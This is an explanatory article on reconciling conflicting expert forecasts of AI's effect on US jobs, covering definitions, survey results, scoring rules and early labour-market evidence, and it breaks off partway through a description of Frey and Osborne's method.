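# Combining sharply divergent expert forecasts of AI's effect on jobs

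## What do forecasts of AI's effect on jobs predict, and how far apart are they?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists, AI company executives and government statisticians have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to employment in the United States. Forecasters in the low-displacement camp expect employment to stay near its trend, while those in the high-displacement camp expect AI to cut it sharply within about a decade. Some in the high-displacement camp expect these cuts to push unemployment past 10%.

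Anyone who has to plan now, such as a state agency setting aside money for unemployment benefits, needs something more usable than a list of conflicting forecasts. Forecasting researchers have several ways of turning many forecasts into one. They can average them, or run a Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and answer again. They can give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, open the question to a prediction market or a forecasting tournament, or start from the historical record. All of these methods need forecasts of the same quantity for the same place and date, but published forecasts of AI and jobs mostly differ in at least one of these.

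### Similar numbers, different quantities

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a nurse. AI can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and may take over the charting of vital signs, but it cannot bathe a patient. Exposure alone doesn't determine whether a hospital will employ fewer nurses. In *Gen-AI* (2024), Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and thought that roughly half of the exposed jobs might benefit. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted 47% is also an exposure figure. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes their later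 remark that the study "wasn't even a prediction".

Displacement means workers losing particular jobs to technology, whether or not they find others. Estimates of displacement depend heavily on the assumption used to convert exposure into job losses. According to American Action Forum, the consultancy McKinsey once assumed that automating 10% of an occupation's hours removes 10% of its jobs. An employer could instead keep everyone and produce more.

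Net employment is the total number of people employed, after jobs lost and jobs created. An illustration from Anthropic shows how much it can differ from displacement. Between 2026 and 2030, AI displaces 2.5 of every 100 US workers from knowledge work. By the end of that period, 1.8 of them have moved to other occupations and 0.7 still need to. A journalist could accurately report either that AI displaces 2.5% of workers or that it leaves 0.7% without work.

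The official unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force participation rate is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. A laid-off bookkeeper who sends out applications raises the unemployment rate. If she gives up and retires early, she is no longer counted as unemployed, and the participation rate falls. Unemployment can therefore stay flat while many people stop working.

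Some of the best-known "AI and jobs" forecasts actually predict gross domestic product (GDP) or productivity, and they don't imply any particular number of jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that standard economic models leave the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment undetermined and treat the long-run effect as neutral. A modest productivity forecast therefore does not by itself imply that job losses will be small.

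### The headline forecasts

At the low end, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, forecast productivity rather than jobs. He calculated in 2024 that realistic near-term use of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. According to Karger and colleagues, he reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. In April 2026 he was still unconvinced by warnings of mass white-collar job losses, according to MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning of a white-collar* (2026).

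The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of economic policy, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Karger and colleagues call these gains modest. But *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists a Penn Wharton estimate, also from 2025, among forecasts comparable to its own middle scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of 1.5% by 2035, and a reader who saw only the label "low" or "middle" would miss the discrepancy.

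In the middle of the range, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists put the gain at about 1.5 points a year. In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), the bank's economists estimated that wide adoption would displace 6 to 7% of US workers but raise unemployment by only about half a point during the transition, because most of those displaced would find other work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, with slower growth for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff.

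Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast at the high end. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That forecast is still cited as his view, but his later statements are softer and less specific. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, he suggested that once AI automates 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was warning again, without the percentages, of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss".

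Other company leaders have also changed their views or disagree with one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned about entry-level work in 2025, but said in May 2026 that he had been "pretty wrong" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expects AI to be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia expects no effect on the number of jobs. Both could be right, since Suleyman is talking about exposure and Huang about net employment.

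Forecasts differ even within Anthropic. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment would not be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". His forecast and Amodei's could both come true, because his ends in mid-2027 and Amodei's in May 2030. McCrory also co-wrote the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which put unemployment at the start of 2030 at 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9%, against 3.8% without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. In the worst one, AI affects 30% of all tasks in the economy but raises unemployment by about eight points, which suggests that exposure to AI and unemployment are only loosely connected.

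The table groups the forecasts by what they measure.

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Total factor productivity growth | About ten years | +0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | GDP level | 2035; 2075 | +1.5%; +3.7% |
| OECD | 2025 | Labor productivity growth, highly exposed countries | Ten years | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Labor productivity growth | Ten years | About +1.5 points a year |
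| IMF | 2024 | Exposure | None | 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies |
| Suleyman | By May 2026 | Exposure, white-collar work | 18 months | "Most" |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Displacement, US | Transition to wide adoption | 6–7% of workers |
| Amodei, in Axios | May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs lost | One to five years | Half |
| BLS | 2025 | Net employment, US | 2024–2034 | +3.1% |
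| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Participation; unemployment | 2030 | 61.0%; 5.0% (medians) |
| McCrory, in Lichtenberg | July 2026 | Unemployment | One year | Not noticeably higher because of AI |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | Unemployment, three scenarios | Start of 2030 | 3.9%, 4.6%, 11.9% |
| Amodei, in Axios | May 2025 | Unemployment | One to five years | 10–20% |
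| Amodei | June 2026 | Enduring job loss | None | "Decent possibility" |

### One scale for the forecasts that concern employment

An identity connects the official rates to the number of people at work:

employment = adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The employed share of adults is a convenient common scale for comparing forecasts. The economists in the survey gave median forecasts of 61.0% labor force participation and 5.0% unemployment in 2030, compared with 62.6% and about 4% in January 2025.

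- 2025: 0.626 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.601
- 2030: 0.610 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.580

The employed share of adults falls from 60.1% to 58.0%, a relative drop of about 3.6%. With roughly 270 million adults, nearly six million fewer people would be working than if the share had held steady. Total employment need not fall, though, because 3.7% growth in the adult population over the five years would keep the number of people with jobs unchanged. The BLS projection of 3.1% growth in a decade is for total employment, so it could be consistent with a falling employed share.

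About 2.6 points of the 3.6% drop come from lower participation and only about one from higher unemployment. Most of the participation part has little to do with AI, because the US population is aging. When Karger and colleagues asked the same economists to assume slow AI progress, their median forecast for participation in 2030 was 61.5%, only half a point higher than without that assumption. The size of the drop also depends a good deal on the starting forecast. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for Congress, expects participation to average 62.4% over 2025–2029. With that figure and 5.0% unemployment, the formula gives a drop of only about 1.4%.

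Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, since the economist with the median forecast for participation may not be the one with the median forecast for unemployment. If three forecasters expect participation of 62%, 61% and 56%, and unemployment of 4%, 9% and 5% respectively, the medians are 61% and 5%, which give an employed share of 58.0%. But the forecasters' own employed shares are 59.5%, 55.5% and 53.2%, with a median of 55.5%. Calculating the median correctly requires the individual answers, because each forecaster's employed share has to be worked out before taking the median.

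Amodei, like Korinek and colleagues, gives an unemployment rate but no participation rate, so the next table uses the January 2025 participation rate for both. This is optimistic for the bleaker cases, where many people would presumably stop looking for work.

| Forecast for about 2030 | Participation | Unemployment | Employed share of adults | Change from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 62.6% (held) | 3.9% | 60.2% | +0.1% |
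| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 62.6% (held) | 4.6% | 59.7% | −0.6% |
| Economists' medians | 61.0% | 5.0% | 58.0% | −3.6% |
| Amodei, low end | 62.6% (held) | 10% | 56.3% | −6.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 62.6% (held) | 11.9% | 55.2% | −8.2% |
| Amodei, high end | 62.6% (held) | 20% | 50.1% | −16.7% |

The economists forecast a much larger drop in employment than the substantial scenario does, mainly because their figure includes a fall in labor force participation, most of it due to aging. With participation held at 62.6% for them as well, their drop is about 1%, still slightly more than the scenario's 0.6%. On a like-for-like basis, the gap between the median economist and Amodei is about 5 to 16 percentage points of employment. This disagreement is real and very large, but it is narrower and better defined than the gap between "47% of jobs" and "0.07 points a year",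 which measure different things.

### How much the wording matters

Forecasters can appear to disagree because they answered differently worded questions. The clearest example is a late-2023 survey of AI researchers, which now matters mainly as history. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that question was 2116.

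The forecast date for machines that could fill every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would do. One plausible cause is that the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, and a respondent who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to imagine machines replacing all of them. The question format also affected the dates. Researchers who gave the probability for a fixed year tended to imply later dates than those who gave the year for a fixed probability.

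No comparable experiment exists for the headline forecasts of unemployment, so nobody knows how much Amodei's answer would change if he were asked a different question. His warning has already changed in retelling, from half of entry-level white-collar jobs in Axios to half of white-collar jobs in Rogelberg, which is many more people.

### Turning a prediction into something one can score

A single figure such as "5% unemployment" doesn't show how certain the forecaster is. Forecasters can show this by giving percentiles, usually a few, which are values they think the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. For example, an economist whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for unemployment in 2030 are 4%, 5% and 10% thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 5% (the median) and has a one in ten chance of exceeding 10%. This economist could be classed as a low-displacement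 forecaster and still agree with Amodei's claim that unemployment *could* reach 10%. Some of the apparent disagreement between the camps may arise because one side reports the middle of its distribution and the other reports the tail.

"Could" also makes the claim impossible to check. If unemployment is 5% in May 2030, Amodei can fairly say that the risk existed but did not come about. McCrory's forecast has a different weakness, because economists may argue for years over whether a rise in unemployment happened "because of AI". Forecasting researchers avoid such problems by naming in advance the data source and date that will settle a question. They might ask for the probability that the BLS unemployment rate for May 2030 will be 10% or higher. Everybody will agree on the outcome, but the question leaves out the cause, which is a real loss for anyone who cares about AI in particular.

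Once forecasters give probabilities for questions that resolve, others can measure their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many questions, because a forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a single event that then happened may have been badly wrong or just unlucky.

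The most common score for a single yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to unemployment of 10% or more in May 2030:

- if it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- if it does not, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

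Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Moving an answer toward the crowd's, or exaggerating it for attention, therefore makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a member of the high-displacement camp gives the May 2030 event a 60% chance and a member of the low-displacement camp gives it 2%. They would score 0.36 and 0.0004 respectively if unemployment stays below 10%, and 0.16 and 0.96 if it reaches 10%. The gap would be large either way, but it would rest on a single event, and neither forecast can be scored before spring 2030.

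## Why do informed people disagree so much?

Even on a common scale, the median economist's forecast and Dario Amodei's differ by 5 to 16 percentage points of employment. The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and that if they expected the same AI, they would mostly expect the same economy. But when Karger and colleagues tested that idea in their survey, they concluded that economists who imagine the same AI still make very different forecasts for growth and jobs.

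How to combine the forecasts depends largely on whether the experts disagree about AI or about how the economy will respond to it. If they disagree about AI, the best forecasters of AI progress deserve the most weight, and the camps should converge after watching the technology for a few more years. If they disagree about the economy, they could still disagree after seeing the same AI arrive.

### The case that the dispute is about AI

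Cunningham compared 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. The extra growth they predict ranges from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points a year in GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Forecasters' assumptions about AI differ enormously. Acemoglu estimates that AI can do or speed up 20% of US tasks, and he assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves about 27% of its labor cost, and labor makes up a little over half of total costs, so productivity rises by only about 0.7% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in their main scenario that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years, and growth reaches about 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement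 on AI and the Economy* also starts from the contrast between Acemoglu and Korinek, and the first of its three questions is which jobs AI can automate.

The share of tasks explains only part of the gap. Raising that share from 4.6% to 100% in Acemoglu's calculation would give about 15% over ten years, still far less than 18% every year. The rest comes from different assumptions about what the machines do. In Acemoglu's calculation they modestly reduce the cost of a task, while in Korinek and Suh's model they replace workers outright and the economy can keep building more of them.

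Some forecasts in Cunningham's table also fit his argument badly. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence on each term differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. Much of that difference comes from the economic question of how many tasks firms will find worthwhile to automate. Even Acemoglu's 23% is a judgment about profit as much as capability.

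Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI has improved very quickly and will go on doing so, but he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Epoch AI's researchers also take rapid progress seriously, but when they added bottlenecks such as labor frictions to the GATE model, growth slowed less than they had expected, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. They concluded that nobody should be confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. GATE's lead author has said that he does not predict 30% growth over the next ten years.

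### What Karger and colleagues asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of these had finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

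Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
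- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions cover what AI can do but don't specify how many firms use it.

Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, and the economists' averages were 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, first all things considered and then assuming each scenario in turn. Karger and colleagues use the second set, called conditional forecasts, to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy.

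| Group | Number | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts disagree far more among themselves than with each other, so the two camps do not correspond to the two professions. AI experts expect higher labor force participation in 2050 than economists do, although they also expect a larger fall if AI progress is rapid.

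The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. If AI progress is rapid, Karger and colleagues give the economists' 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. With today's adult population, the bottom of that range would mean around 45 million fewer people in the labor force than at the January 2025 rate, while the top would be less than two percentage points below that rate.

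As in the 2030 forecasts, AI explains only part of the expected fall in labor force participation. Economists expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, so rapid progress adds about four points to the fall, or roughly 10 million people. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 62%, almost three points above the economists' forecast for slow progress.

Unemployment hardly moves in these forecasts. The median economist expects 5% in 2050, or 6% if progress is rapid, while AI experts expect 8% in the rapid case. Economists who foresee heavy job losses mostly expect people to stop looking for work.

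### Splitting the disagreement into parts

To find out where the spread in the forecasts comes from, Karger and colleagues used variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which can be split into parts that add up exactly to the total. For this calculation they merged the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving only two possibilities, rapid progress or anything less.

Suppose there are only two forecasters, A and B, and each forecasts participation in 2050.

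| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Participation if rapid | Participation otherwise | Standard deviation in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 56% | 5 points |
| B | 10% | 55% | 61% | 5 points |

Both sides think that rapid AI progress would lower labor force participation by six percentage points. They disagree about how likely rapid progress is and about where participation would head without it.

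Now toss a coin to choose A or B, choose a scenario using that person's probabilities, and draw an outcome from that person's forecast. Rapid progress comes up 25% of the time. A supplies 80% of those cases, so their average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51%. A supplies 40% of the other cases, and their average is 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 61 = 59%. The total variance has four parts:

1. *Each person's own uncertainty within a scenario.* Both have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 5² = 25.
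2. *Disagreement within a scenario.* In the rapid cases, A is 1 point from the average of 51 and B is 4 points from it, which gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4. In the other cases the same sum is 0.4 × 3² + 0.6 × 2² = 6. Weighting by how often each scenario comes up gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5.
3. *Each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.* The two scenario averages are 8 points apart, and 8² = 64. A's uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and B's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Their average, 0.165, times 64 is 10.56.
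4. *Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.* A and B are each 0.15 away from their average of 0.25, and 0.15² × 64 = 1.44.

The total is 42.5. The next table shows each part as a share of the total, alongside the real results for participation in 2050.

| Part of the variance | A and B | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 59% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
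| Disagreement within a scenario | 13% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 25% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

More than half of the variance in the economists' forecasts, 56.7%, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen at a given level of AI capability. This share doesn't count as disagreement, because two economists who give the same wide range agree with each other. Another 39.7% comes from economists expecting different outcomes in the same scenario, and 0.2% comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Counting only these last two shares, beliefs about AI progress account for about 0.5% of the disagreement.

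The method could have supported Cunningham's view. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasters of GDP growth who have similar ideas about the economy. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. In that example, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for 3%.

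### How much weight the 0.2% can bear

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides much of the disagreement about AI. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. They agreed much more about rapid progress, with the middle half giving it between about 7% and 20%. Merging puts the dispute over slow versus moderate progress into the 39.7%, as if it were about economics. The distortion is probably small for 2030, because the economists' median participation forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.8 points apart.

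The 0.2% also depends on how much economists expect AI to change participation, because step 4 multiplies the disagreement about probabilities by the squared gap between the scenarios. The published shares imply that this gap is only about four points for participation in 2050. With a gap that small, disagreement about AI would make up less than a tenth of the variance even if half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain that it would not happen. That supports Karger and colleagues in one way, since the belief that very capable AI would change participation by only four points is a belief about economics. But a panel that expected such AI to halve participation would produce quite a different split.

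A larger problem is that the 39.7%, which Karger and colleagues describe as disagreement about the economic effects of AI, need not be about AI. A and B agree exactly on what rapid AI would do, and their disagreement within scenarios comes entirely from different starting points. Something similar seems to be true of the real economists. The merged slow and moderate scenario accounts for 32.2 of the 39.7 points, and the rapid scenario for only 7.4. The economists' central forecasts for 2050 have a standard deviation of about four points if progress is slow or moderate and about five if it is rapid. So most of their disagreement would remain without rapid AI, and part of it must concern aging, immigration and retirement.

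Karger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each scenario combines office work with robotics, so two people who both assume "rapid" progress may picture different capabilities. To keep outliers from dominating, the calculation treats any growth forecast above 10% as 10% and any participation rate below 45% as 45%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%, and about a seventh of the economists' combined forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress lies below 45%. Cutting off these extremes makes the disagreement look smaller, particularly about the effects of rapid progress.

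The people who answered may also be unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but made no such adjustment for the AI experts. The panel has few, if any, people with views as extreme as Amodei's.

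Opinions about AI may also have changed since. In a separate survey in February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% here. The two groups' economic forecasts were still very similar, as one would expect if Karger and colleagues are right about economists. Cunningham's explanation may still better account for the gap between economists and the most alarmed people in the AI industry, whom the survey mostly missed.

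### What the economists disagree about

The most basic disagreement is over whether AI takes over tasks faster than firms create new ones. Bookkeeping software may remove the job of entering invoices but create work in checking the software's output. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. Among chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% where employers did not. These tasks included drafting material, reviewing AI output and writing rules for AI use. People who expect little displacement think new tasks will keep appearing. Those who expect a lot would reply that a sufficiently capable AI can check the invoices too, so the new tasks would also be automated.

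Experts also disagree about demand. When AI makes workers more productive, the price of what they produce tends to fall, and customers buy more. Suppose AI lets each translator handle twice as many pages and the price of a page halves. Whether translators lose work depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The number of pages sold rises by a factor of 2^*e*, and the number of translators needed changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1).

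- With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as many pages, and agencies need 41% more translators.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as many pages, and agencies need 29% fewer.

The same technology adds jobs where demand is elastic and removes them where it is inelastic. Aghion and Bunel point to French data in which automation raised demand for labor, both in the firms that automated and across their industries. But nobody has good estimates of elasticity for most of the work that AI might change, and elasticity can fall once people have as much of something as they want.

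The surveyed economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting little change in growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Goldman Sachs economists also estimate that productivity booms have begun about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology.

Adoption can mean anything from trying a chatbot to handing most work over to AI, though. Chatbots spread within two years of ChatGPT's launch, but daily use remained uncommon. In Denmark, 40% of workers in exposed occupations whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, and only 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff, the figures were 93% and 28%. Economists seem to have depth of use in mind. Their median forecast is that AI will assist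 with 10% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with only 24% even if progress is rapid. Someone who thinks firms will hand over most work as soon as AI can do it will expect far larger job losses from the same technology.

Finally, economists disagree about whether the harm to workers would be lost jobs or lower pay. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario, output grows at 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%, but everyone stays employed because wages fall until employers want to hire everybody. A forecaster could therefore accept this scenario and still predict low unemployment. In practice, minimum wages, benefits and people's unwillingness to work for very little would turn some of the fall in wages into lost jobs.

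### Why the employment data have not settled it

Several years of data since ChatGPT have not clearly favored one camp. The evidence that best fits the high-displacement camp is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. In August 2025, the paper reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The August 2026 update, with data to June, puts the gap at 19%.

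The rise from 13% to 19% overstates the change because the two figures come from different methods. The 13% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% is a simpler comparison of how employment has changed since November 2022 for two groups of workers aged 22 to 25. Employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths, which leaves a gap of 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). On this simpler measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in 11 months.

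Other details are also consistent with AI being the cause. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline for young workers is concentrated where people use AI to do a task outright, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with the task. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so the decline would largely not appear in layoff data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the knowledge people learn from textbooks and courses, while experienced workers also have practical knowledge that is harder to replace.

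They do not claim that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account for other factors. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, with a margin of error that includes zero. How to interpret this is a matter of judgment. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may affect them through their education, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. More and less exposed occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys, although a 2026 study by Tucker found broadly similar patterns in government administrative records.

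The Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which employers promoted chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records up to December 2024 and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived (difference-in-differences). The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for none of the decline. If AI were the cause, one would expect a sharper decline in those workplaces.

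This is the best evidence against a simple AI explanation, but the records stop at the end of 2024, while the US gap kept widening until at least June 2026. The comparison can also miss AI's effects on firms that have not adopted it. Such a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities as problems for all studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. An earlier version of the Danish work, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%, so the revised estimate rules out slightly less.

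Data on the whole labor market are less alarming. According to CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025), researchers at the Yale Budget Lab compared how quickly workers have moved between occupations since November 2022 with how quickly they did so in the early years of computers and the internet. They found no sign that generative AI had disrupted the labor market. Consistent with this, the firms in the ADP sample employed about 6% more people in June 2026 than in November 2022, and about 4% more in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But a measure of the whole occupational mix is poorly suited to detecting a hiring slowdown among people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the Yale result and the 19% gap can both be correct.

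Wage data are also hard to interpret. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. If firms simply needed less labor, we would expect pay to weaken too. AI may be replacing some workers and making others more valuable, which would hold up average pay. Or demand for labor may have fallen and wages may not have responded yet, since that can take years.

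Even if AI caused the whole youth gap, the job losses would be much smaller than the high-displacement forecasts imply. The two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. If none of those affected found other work, the 21-point difference in growth would mean a loss of about 12% of the age group's jobs. Because the age group is less than a tenth of the sample, that is at most about 1.2% of all jobs. Amodei's forecast of 10% unemployment would mean a fall of about 6% in all jobs.

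Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, but extending their trend shows how much would have to change for the high-displacement forecasts to come true. If the gap kept widening by four points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030, and the missing jobs would still make up less than 3% of all employment. For unemployment to reach 10% by 2030, the effect would have to spread to workers over 25, among whom the payroll data show no comparable gap so far, or grow much faster than it has.

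## What became of the occupations that were forecast to disappear?

Forecasts of large job losses from automation predate ChatGPT, and some are old enough to compare with employment data. The most famous is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, working paper 2013, journal version 2017), by an economist and a machine learning researcher at Oxford. It estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Since 2013, the occupations it rated as high-risk have done somewhat worse than the rest, but far less badly than most people took the 47% figure to mean, and many have grown.

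### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

Frey and Osborne began by labelling the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They worked with a group of machine learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford. They read each occupation's description and task list in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought all its tasks were automatable and a 0 otherwise. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals, and a 0 to the rest, including surgeons, clergy and plumbers.

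To extend these labels to 632 more occupations, they used nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that they expected machines to lack for another decade or two. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

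A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then worked out a probability for each occupation:

1. It treats an occupation's nine ratings as a point in nine-dimensional space.
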